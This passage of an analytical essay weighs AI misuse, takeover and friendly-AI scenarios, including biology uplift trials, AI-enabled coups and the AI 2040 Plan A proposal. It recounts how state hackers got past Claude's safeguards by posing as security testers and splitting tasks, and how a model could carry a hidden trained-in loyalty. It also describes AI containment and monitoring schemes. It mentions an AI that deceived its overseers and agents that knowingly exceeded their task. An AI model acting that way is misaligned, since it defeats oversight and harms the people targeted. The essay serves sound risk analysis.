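| 100 of the 1,000 have it | (100 × 5% × 0.6%) + (900 × 5% × 0.2%) | 0.12 |
| All 1,000 have it | 1,000 × 5% × 0.6% | 0.30 |
| All have it, and twice as many try | 1,000 × 10% × 0.6% | 0.60 |
| All have it, but suppliers' checks stop three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded | 1,000 × 5% × 0.15% | 0.075 |

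Access matters as much as uplift here. If only 100 of the 1,000 people can use the model, it adds a tenth as much danger. A model with a tenth of the uplift would add that same amount if all 1,000 could use it. So a modest model that anyone can download may deserve as much concern as a much better one behind a company's safeguards.

The fourth row shows an effect that tests of uplift usually miss because they measure whether people succeed. A model could also persuade more people to try, by encouraging them or making the task look easy. Guerra lists motivation among the effects that researchers find hard to assess. The last row shows that a defence can more than cancel the uplift without any change to the AI.

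The expected number of attacks differs from the probability of at least one. If attacks happen independently at a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of at least one is about 26% in the next year and about 95% over ten years. Even at the original rate of 0.1, the ten-year chance is about 63%, so an attack within a decade would not prove that AI had caused it.

The formula also applies the same rates to everyone, which can be badly wrong. Suppose that ten trained biologists also want to carry out the attack, and that each of their attempts has a 10% chance of success without AI. If 5% of them try each year, they add 0.05 expected attacks, half as many as the 1,000 novices produce. A study of novices would not measure how AI affects those ten.

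Finally, help with an easy task can't make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack requires several tasks and people already succeed at one of them half the time, perfect help with that task can at most double the overall chance. A storyteller should therefore say which task most people now fail at and how the AI helps with it.

### The laboratory trial

The best direct evidence about uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together imitate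 building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The people with AI did somewhat better at four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

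The trial couldn't have shown that AI gives novices no uplift. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

They later combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If those ratios applied to a whole attack, the invented rate of 0.1 attacks a year would become 0.14, but anything from 0.07 to 0.26 would fit the data. So the trial is decent evidence against a tenfold uplift from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence against a twofold one.

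The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, and they practised tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. But they could work only during four-hour sessions and could not study at home, whereas a determined group could take years, ask experts for help under a pretext, and divide the work.

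### Why old failures and new test scores both mislead

The models in the trial were already out of date when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. If novices failed partly because the AI recommended the wrong materials, a more accurate model could help a good deal, whereas it would help little if they had failed only for lack of hands-on practice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models of 2026 do give more accurate advice. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with those models, so it is still unknown how much they would raise the number of people who finish.

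Test scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure measures correct answers, and an attack also requires materials and physical work, so it would be a mistake to put 4.16 into the formula and expect attacks to rise from 0.1 to 0.42 a year.

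The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a beginner would get out of it, because the beginner doesn't know what to ask or which answers to doubt. An expert might get much more. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

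People who work in biosecurity disagree about how much attackers' inexperience protects society. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that society should not rely on it, because the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Yet about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though the laboratory already had everything they needed. Inexperience evidently stops most people for at least a couple of months, but checks on suppliers are still needed.

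### The espionage campaign of 2025

In computer attacks, the gap between a test and a real attack is much smaller, because the whole attack can take place on computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models against about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic was confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

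The case includes every step of a misuse story. The group had intent, and it got access through Anthropic's service. It got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and responded by closing the accounts and warning the victims, but some of the attacks had already succeeded.

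The 80–90% figure is the share of the work the AI did, which is different from uplift. State hackers broke into companies long before they had AI, and this group might have reached the same targets with more staff. The AI probably let it attack more organisations at once, so the uplift was mostly in scale. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. The account comes from Anthropic alone, and outsiders had few technical details to check it against. Still, the campaign makes it hard to argue that safeguards on a commercial model will reliably keep out a skilled group.

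### What the declared cyber levels mean

Abilities grew quickly after that. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as having reached its High level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can remove the limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

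These levels are the developer's own judgements, and OpenAI doesn't wait for proof before acting on them. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. A reader who sees "High" in a story should check whether the company showed that the model had the ability or just hadn't ruled it out.

A level is also weak evidence of how many attackers will benefit. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It still gave Astra a restricted release, so it evidently thought its new safeguards were good enough. In the formula, Critical skills raise the chance of success, and the restrictions reduce the number of people who can use those skills. A story's writer has to explain how thieves copy the model, or how a rival publishes one as good, because either event would remove that protection. Defenders can also use such a model to find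 the same flaws as attackers and fix them first.

### Seizing power with a loyal AI

In some misuse stories, a small group uses AI to take over a country. Such a group has traditionally needed the help of many other people, who could refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse.

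Replacing commanders with machines could make a coup much harder to stop. In an invented example, a coup needs ten commanders, each has a 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If machines that always obey their owner replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, but these machines would obey their owner regardless.

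| Whose cooperation a coup needs | How AI could replace it | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Armed robots and drones that obey one leader | Laws on who commands them, and any built-in refusal of illegal orders |
| Officials who carry out decisions | AI systems that do their jobs | Oversight by courts, parliament and the officials who remain |
| Planners, hackers and analysts | Very capable AI that only the plotters can use | Controls inside the AI company, and rivals with similar AI |
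| Engineers who would notice a plot | A loyalty to the plotters hidden in the AI during training | Independent audits, and staff who would report it |

Hidden loyalty is the most worrying of these possibilities, because many institutions may end up using the same AI model. If an AI company's leader secretly trains a model to serve him, and the army and the government both adopt it, he doesn't have to recruit anyone in either. The AI would behave like the spy in the debate about *AI 2027*, except that it would work for a person. Making AI follow its developers' wishes would not help, because the plotter is one of those developers.

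For the plot to succeed, however, armies would have to depend on machines for most of what soldiers do, which is not yet true anywhere. The plotters would also need a clear lead in AI, since a government with equally good AI could discover the plot or fight back. In a less dramatic version that needs fewer machines, an elected leader uses AI for surveillance and propaganda, staffs government offices with AI systems that never object, and weakens the courts over several years. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies gradually without AI, so the storyteller only needs to show that AI would make this easier.

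One of the main defences against terrorism makes this danger worse. Limiting a dangerous model to a few approved users reduces the number of people who could attack with it, but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent institutions share access to the most capable systems and that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups. A story in which restricting the best AI stops terrorists should therefore also make clear who controls access and who can inspect what the users do with it.

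### Grading several misuse stories together

Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, compares such stories for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst possible outcomes of AI. Martin counts any catastrophe that results from human decisions as misuse, including a war that nobody planned. Each story gets one score from 1 to 10 for how likely it is and another for how likely it is to destroy humanity's long-term potential if it happens. The overall ratings for three kinds of story are these:

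| Kind of story | Plausibility | Severity | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| War that AI causes or makes worse | Moderate | High | Wars have often been how new technology did its worst damage, and there are clear routes to catastrophe |
| Permanent worldwide totalitarian rule | Low | Moderate to high | Totalitarian states are rare, and a modest drift towards authoritarian rule seems more likely |
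| Decay, in which society becomes steadily more fragile | High | Low to moderate | No single failure leads clearly to a permanent catastrophe, except perhaps the spread of dangerous weapons |

Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat. A fourth category covers futures that look pleasant but fall far short of what they could have been. It has question marks in both columns because rating it depends on philosophical assumptions.

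Grading the stories together, rather than one at a time, stops the most vivid one from getting all the attention. It also separates how likely a story is from how much damage it would do, which people easily confuse. A likely story with limited damage can still matter because it makes other disasters more likely. Some precautions may be worth taking against an unlikely story if its consequences would be terrible.

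The scores are too rough for much arithmetic, though. Martin says they rest on intuition and are meant only to show which stories deserve more study. An 8 for likelihood and a 4 for severity give the same product as a 4 for likelihood and an 8 for severity, but the first pair could describe frequent cyberattacks and the second a small chance of permanent dictatorship. A story that scores 8 for likelihood isn't necessarily twice as likely as one that scores 4. The categories are also so broad that terrorists with engineered pathogens, perhaps the clearest case of misuse, fall under "decay" together with addictive entertainment.

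The low rating for totalitarianism also shows the danger of judging a story by how often something has happened before. Totalitarian states are rare partly because a dictator has to keep so many people obedient, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to remove that obstacle. If they are right, the story is more likely than the historical record suggests. If armies and governments still need large numbers of people who can refuse orders, Martin's "low" is about right.

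## Judging stories in which superintelligence turns out friendly

For a superintelligence to turn out well, both takeover and misuse have to fail. The AI needs good goals, nobody can be allowed to use it for bad ends, and people have to be content with the result years later. In 2001, when few other people took the question seriously, Yudkowsky began to work out what this would require.

### From friendly AI to humanity's considered wishes

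Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a book-length design for a friendly superintelligence. He expected fixed rules to fail, because an AI that could rewrite itself would eventually meet situations its programmers had never imagined. He wanted the AI to treat its goals as a rough description of what its programmers meant, and their corrections as evidence about that meaning. If they had described a goal badly, the AI would want them to fix it.

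That leaves the question of what the programmers should want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B. Yudkowsky also argued that if every group planned to give its AI the same procedure, they would have less reason to fight over who built it. He soon considered the document out of date, but it is still the best-known answer to the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve.

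Later versions differ mainly in how many powerful AIs there are and how freely they act.

| Version | How it deals with hostile AI | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| One benevolent AI | It becomes powerful first and stops anyone from building a hostile rival | Its goals must be right, because nobody can overrule it afterwards |
| Many AIs in balance | Each AI, and the people it serves, can resist the others | Defence keeps up with attack, and the AIs don't join forces against people |
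| AIs as tools | AIs answer questions and do narrow jobs, while people make the decisions | Everybody refrains from building AIs that act on their own |

Buterin's hopes for widespread defences belong to the second version. Karnofsky argued for the third in 2012, using the example of map software, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Competition works against this version, because a company whose AI only makes suggestions has to wait for a person to approve every step and loses time to a competitor whose AI does the work. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks alone, so a plausible story about tools needs a reason why they would stop.

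### What every version needs

The AI's goals have to stay good as its abilities grow. An AI may behave well today partly because it has few opportunities to do otherwise. It may also design its own successors, and small errors in passing on its goals can add up. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing them on intact, the chance that they survive is about 82% after ten generations and 49% after 35. Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that wants people to correct its goals is one answer, since people could then repair such errors, provided that its successors keep wanting this too.

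Somebody also has to decide whose values count, and combining people's wishes is hard. Suppose three equally large groups rank three futures. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whichever future is chosen, a majority would swap it for another. Yudkowsky's procedure avoids this by acting only where wishes agree, and it takes less agreement to block an action than to require one. But if people agree on very little, the AI may do too little to stop a hostile rival. The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in 2020 that we look instead for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept. This is more modest and easier to imagine in practice, though people also disagree about what is fair.

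An AI strong enough to stop every hostile competitor is also strong enough to impose its own mistakes on everyone. Spreading power among many AIs reduces that danger but creates more AIs that could go wrong.

Finally, people have to accept the transition. They may lose their jobs, and their votes may come to matter less, long before they see most of the benefits. If half the population wants to destroy the data centres, the story needs a way to win them over or overrule them, and overruling them would make it hard to still call the outcome friendly.

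### Whether anyone can specify or verify friendliness

One objection to all such stories is that nobody can write down what a friendly AI should do. Human values are complicated and partly unspoken, and a powerful AI might satisfy the exact words of a goal in some horrible way. The usual reply is that an AI can learn human values from examples, so nobody needs to write them down. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 already understood ordinary human values well enough to tell good outcomes from bad ones in most everyday cases, which many people had expected to be much harder.

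Yudkowsky and others answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. The Hugging Face agents support this view, because they knew they were going beyond their task and did so anyway. Barnett's argument still removes one old worry, since developers who want to train an AI to follow human values at least have a system that can recognise those values.

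Another objection is that nobody could verify that an AI is friendly. Some critics base this on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which shows that no general method can determine for every program whether it will behave in a given way. But developers only need to verify the AI they build. It's easy to prove that a program that counts to ten will stop, and engineers could in principle build an AI in a form that makes such proofs possible. Today's neural networks don't have that form. Even a proof would only show that the AI does what its specification says, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the specification.

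Testing is the practical alternative, but it only supports conclusions about situations similar to the tests. If an AI behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 similar situations. We can't extend that estimate to an AI that holds power over humanity, because that situation differs from the tests and nobody can rehearse it safely.

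The objection therefore refutes the claim that friendliness is already within reach, but it doesn't show that friendliness is impossible. Some stories need less than a complete proof. For example, an AI that reliably accepts correction could have imperfect values for years without causing a disaster. Anyone telling a friendly story should state whether it assumes a complete proof or an AI that accepts correction, because "researchers solve alignment" is a necessary step with its own probability.

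### Four ways for humanity to survive

Humanity might also survive without friendly AI. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne set out the possibilities in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can turn out false in two ways, which gives four kinds of survival story:

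- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Friendly AI is only one case in the alignment category. The category also includes an AI that cares nothing for people but leaves for another planet, since it would spare them too.

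AI can destroy humanity only if all four stories fail, so their chances of failing are multiplied together, as the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises are. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Survival story | Chance that it comes true if those above it fail | Futures it saves, out of 1,000 | Futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 90 | 810 |
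| Alignment | 50% | 405 | 405 |
| Oversight | 20% | 81 | 324 |

Multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.324, or a 32% chance of catastrophe. Humanity survives in 676 of 1,000 futures, and alignment accounts for 405 of those, about 60%. Someone who considers alignment hopeless gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, since one of the other three stories may still come true. To be more than 90% sure of catastrophe, a person has to think that all four have almost no chance. If each had even a 3% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 89%.

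This makes the method a good check on extreme pessimism, though it is open to the multiple-stage fallacy. Bans and oversight also have to last. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

The four stories call for different policies. Someone who expects a technical plateau can mostly leave AI companies alone, but a ban needs treaties and inspectors. A plan can also rely on several of the stories in turn, as the most detailed friendly story so far does.

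### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A in July 2026. According to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*, it is a recommendation, not a prediction, though the group considers it "plausible enough to aim for". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that under the rules of the exercise, the American government makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

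In the story, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president offers China joint regulation. China accepts because it shares the United States' fears about losing control, and because it is behind and a slowdown helps it catch up. Without the deal, the world would have reached superintelligence around 2030.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal depends on monitoring computer chips. Only a few companies can design or make the best ones, and the data centres that hold them are enormous and use as much electricity as a city. The two governments track new chips from the factory, trace existing ones through sales records, and send inspectors to each other's data centres. Alexander says this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

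Kokotajlo described the four principles behind the deal in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Buy time: countries prohibit AI from improving itself at runaway speed.
- Total research transparency: companies publish how they train their AI and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Spread AI widely: companies in many countries are able to catch up with the leaders.
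- Keep progress reversible: if the deal collapses, governments can destroy the data centres built since it began.

The last principle leads to the strangest part of the plan, in which the United States builds new data centres in Mongolia and China builds them in Canada, where each could easily destroy the other's. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War idea that neither side will fire its nuclear weapons if both would be destroyed. The targets are machines, so an attack need not kill anybody.

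Even during the slowdown, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, according to Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*. As AI takes over most jobs, the government shares out the income from fees on chips and robots. In 2035 the countries stop advancing AI once it equals the best human experts in every field. Because they don't assume this AI is friendly, they keep it in data centres with connections so slow that copying it out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch everything it does. Vast numbers of copies work on alignment under these conditions.

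By 2040 the regulators are confident enough to hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to aligned AI. The AI would control the nuclear missiles, for example, and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Elected and other human leaders would still make everyday policy. The countries then resume work toward superintelligence, and people could no longer shut down all the AIs.

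Plan A relies first on a temporary ban, then on oversight and finally on alignment. It covers the problem of rivals fairly fully, but the question of whose values count in less detail. Each country would either choose values for its own AIs or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts.

Kokotajlo offers a useful test of whether fears about cheating on a deal are consistent. If a secret project with 1% of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, then without a deal the big companies could do it in a few months with the other 99%, which would be even more dangerous. If progress depends heavily on chips, the secret project would be slow and governments would have time to find it. A critic who assumes fast progress when attacking the deal has to assume it when defending the present situation too.

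### What the authors' odds imply

Hamamoto reports that five of the authors estimate the chance that Plan A will happen at between 3% and 15%. He wrote his summary for a consulting firm with help from AI, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the same range. Friedman also reports that the authors' analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. The 80,000 Hours interview gives a higher range, 5–20%, for "Plan A (or something like it)", which covers more possible agreements.

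If the agreement has a 48% chance of failing, it has a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good condition:

0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6%

0.15 × 0.52 = 7.8%

The paper therefore seems to put the probability of a working ten-year agreement at roughly 2–8%, without accounting for whether the AI at the end of it is aligned.

That is not the probability of a good future. Things could go well without Plan A, and a broken agreement might still have bought some useful years. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, made separate estimates of what would follow if the United States attempted each of several plans from early 2029. Hamamoto reports these for Plan A and for Plan D, in which companies keep racing at nearly full speed:

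| | Plan A | Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | 3–15% | 25–50% |
| Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | 72% | 25% |
| Chance of a great future | 42% | 10% |

Lifland's 42% is meant to cover good and bad attempts at Plan A, so it probably already allows for the agreement failing. Multiplying it by 52% would count those failures twice. Without that multiplication, the chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is between 1.3% and 6.3%.

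### Why a low forecast doesn't refute a recommendation

A recommendation can be better than every alternative, including doing nothing, even if people are unlikely to follow it. Suppose a campaign for Plan A moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. On Lifland's figures, the chance of a takeover is 72% under Plan D and 25% under Plan A, so the campaign lowers the overall chance by 0.47 percentage points (0.01 × (72% − 25%) = 0.47%). The reduction is the same whether Plan A started at 3% or 15%, though the probability of a very unpopular plan may be harder to raise by even one point.

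Lifland's estimates are rough guesses by someone who helped write the plan, and he says he is not confident in the exact numbers. A reader who thinks racing ahead has a 90% chance of ending well will reach a different conclusion.

Showing that a recommendation has low odds is a weaker objection than showing that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere or that a failed attempt would leave the world worse off. Tom Davidson, who also wrote about AI-enabled coups, raises the worry about a failed attempt in the case of Plan A. While the deal holds, countries keep building chips but restrict how companies use them. If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo expects the race to restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so an intelligence explosion could be far faster than it would have been without a deal.

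The destructible data centres are meant to solve this. But Kokotajlo concedes that if an American company announced a fairly convincing plan for safe superintelligence, other countries might be too frightened of wrecking their own economies to destroy anything. Davidson's alternative, which Kokotajlo calls reasonable, would ban new data centres and let algorithms improve, so that anyone who broke the deal would still need years to build more. Kokotajlo prefers his own version mainly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Davidson's objection is all the more serious because Plan A puts the chance of collapse or serious damage so high.

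### Forecasts mixed with hopes

Ngo calls AI 2040 an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't easily tell whether the authors want a given event or just expect it. The clearest case is the handover in 2040, which might be the best future they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to support. Ngo would want a much slower handover, because ordinary people could hardly understand and consent to it in the two years after researchers declare alignment a science. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal begins.

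Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that a story has to choose one path, and that critics would have mocked one without dates. Kokotajlo accepts more of the criticism. He says *Plan A* could have made it clearer that the main policies are recommendations and nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow. This division has exceptions. *Plan A* recommends sharing the income from AI, but the far larger share that Americans receive in the story is a guess about what voters would accept.

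A reader can ask whether someone in the story has to choose each event or whether it follows from earlier choices. For example, if Congress taxes robots and the tax raises a great deal of money, the story needs a political explanation for the tax and an economic explanation for the revenue.

### Whether the politics could work

Friedman objects that the plan assumes the political change it depends on. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Any terms that attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, make the deal hard for the United States to accept. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspections don't solve this problem, because detecting a broken promise doesn't give a country a reason to keep its promises.

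He also thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths. In it, the American president commands private industry as Beijing can, although Congress, the courts and the states would have a say. China opens its research to outsiders as no Chinese government has done. Canada and Mongolia serve as convenient sites, although both have interests of their own.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes the government does what its authors recommend. He defends this by arguing that political limits can change quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union, he points out, were close to being enemies until the Second World War made them allies, and then they coordinated constantly while still spying on each other. More recently, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

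Friedman makes the stronger case about probability. A common enemy was already invading the Soviet Union in 1941, while the danger from AI is still disputed. But his own proposal, a gradual series of narrow agreements with limited inspections, could lead to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo has also moved in this direction, and now wishes the story had begun with domestic American regulation, since China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already restricted its own companies.

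*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the agreement covers in detail how countries would watch each other and destroy each other's chips, but includes almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before it reached that point. When a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in the story, the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout. Experts would also argue about whether a new AI was dangerous, whereas a nuclear launch shows up on radar. The critic adds that monitoring nearly all AI use would give governments extraordinary surveillance power in a world where everybody works through AI.

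One of the authors replied that muddling through is still better with good information than without it, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. This is a fair defence of Plan A against Plan D, but it doesn't answer the worry that leaders would refuse to sign because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies to avoid an uncertain one.

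The group has played about ten tabletop exercises that begin with the United States and China already interested in such a deal. These went better on average than the group's usual games, but some failed badly. In one, the countries restricted chips without making research transparent, made little progress on alignment, and then elected a government that removed the restrictions. In another, researchers solved alignment and the American president used the AI to become a dictator. Because the exercises start after the hardest political step, getting both countries interested, they provide no evidence of how likely that step is.

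### Whether ten years would be enough for alignment

Nate Soares, whom Zvi quotes, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks honest research would probably show that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He would rather see governments shut down the development of more capable AI. He supports an attempt at Plan A only because it might produce evidence frightening enough to bring about a shutdown.

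Plan A's proponents say this alternative might be better than their own plan. They prefer Plan A because they expect any shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, leaving the world to race again with less alignment research done. The disagreement is therefore about how long a deal between rivals could last and how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo is not optimistic about alignment. He thinks that if Plan A fails, the most likely reason is that regulators approved an AI they wrongly believed to be safe, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead.

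Some readers worry that transparency would defeat the chip controls. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that if researchers publish everything, somebody may find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and then anyone could do it. He would restrict the publication of research instead. The plan does try to slow work on algorithms, but a single published discovery of this kind would be enough to ruin the plan, and inspectors could not make the discovery secret again.

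### Doubts about near-omnipotent AI

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. He attributes this to a deep difference in intuition between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who don't. Zvi admits he has found no argument that persuades people like Lee. He adds that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so, because its benefits would then be too small to justify its drawbacks.

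Lee's objection is strongest against the happy middle of the story. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario could include 50% economic growth in one year, and notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The case for some kind of slowdown rests on much weaker assumptions about what AI can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near omnipotent, and a group of AIs at the level of human experts could do serious damage if nobody controlled them. If Lee is right, though, this danger may be a reason for better safeguards but not for a treaty that puts two economies at each other's mercy.

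### AI 2027's slowdown ending

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* departs from the race ending when the committee decides to slow down. Researchers isolate Agent-4, establish that it has been deceiving them, and shut it down. They return to an older system and build new ones whose reasoning people can read. The government pools the computing power of several American companies to stay ahead of China, and the effort produces a superintelligence that does what its overseers want.

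This ending leaves more unexplained than Plan A does. Alignment succeeds within months, despite competition, after years of failure. The ending also leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful technology ever made, so the outcome depends on its members behaving well. Zvi compares the change of course to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. He says the story turns out well in order to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

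The authors now seem to agree that the slowdown ending is a poor plan. AI 2040 includes a "Plan C", in which the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, and refers readers to the slowdown ending for the rest of the story. It calls Plan C better than racing but "still a bad plan". According to Hamamoto, the authors' estimates of the chance that Plan C ends in a takeover range from about 20% to about 70%. The slowdown ending is therefore fine as an illustration that people could still correct their course at a late stage, but a government that copied it would be taking a risk that most of the authors put at a third or more.

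### Holding good and bad endings to the same standard

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. On reflection, he took this as a sign of how hard the problem is. Many people react the same way to takeover stories without reconsidering. Lifland agrees in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any future will include some unlikely details. Anyone who rejects Plan A because Mongolia will never host American data centres should, to be consistent, also reject *AI 2027* because of its robot factories. The alternative is to judge both stories by the steps they depend on.

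The choice of which outcome to break into steps can also tilt the result. Suppose one writer lists six things that must go wrong for a catastrophe, and another lists six that must go right for a good future. If both give each step an 80% chance, the first gets a 26% chance of catastrophe and the second a 26% chance of a good future. Each makes the other's outcome look like the default. A reader can check for this by separately estimating the chances of catastrophe, a good future, and everything in between, such as a world in which AI disappoints or people survive with little power. If the total is far from 100%, at least one of the lists is unfair.

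Stories with good and bad outcomes should also assume the same kind of AI. If an AI can't invent a new weapon quickly because experiments take years, it will also need years to find new medicines. It would get more help with the medicines, since hospitals and volunteers would cooperate and nobody would knowingly help with the weapon. But a story in which AI cures most diseases by 2035 still needs to explain how the trials were finished in time.

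Stories about superintelligence also make assumptions about how people will behave. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, leaders ignore a front-page warning, while in Plan A they reorganise the world economy in time. Either could happen, and Plan A openly assumes the better kind of American government. A writer who makes such an assumption without saying so hides the most doubtful step in the story.

It is reasonable to ask for more evidence when somebody uses a friendly story as a reason to take no precautions. A 5% chance of permanently losing control may be enough to justify expensive safety work, but a 60% chance that all will be well is not enough to justify doing none. This follows from how much harm each mistake would do, and the same reasoning applies to delay. About 60 million people die every year, and if a friendly superintelligence could save many of them, people who recommend waiting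 ten years have to count the deaths it would have prevented in that time.
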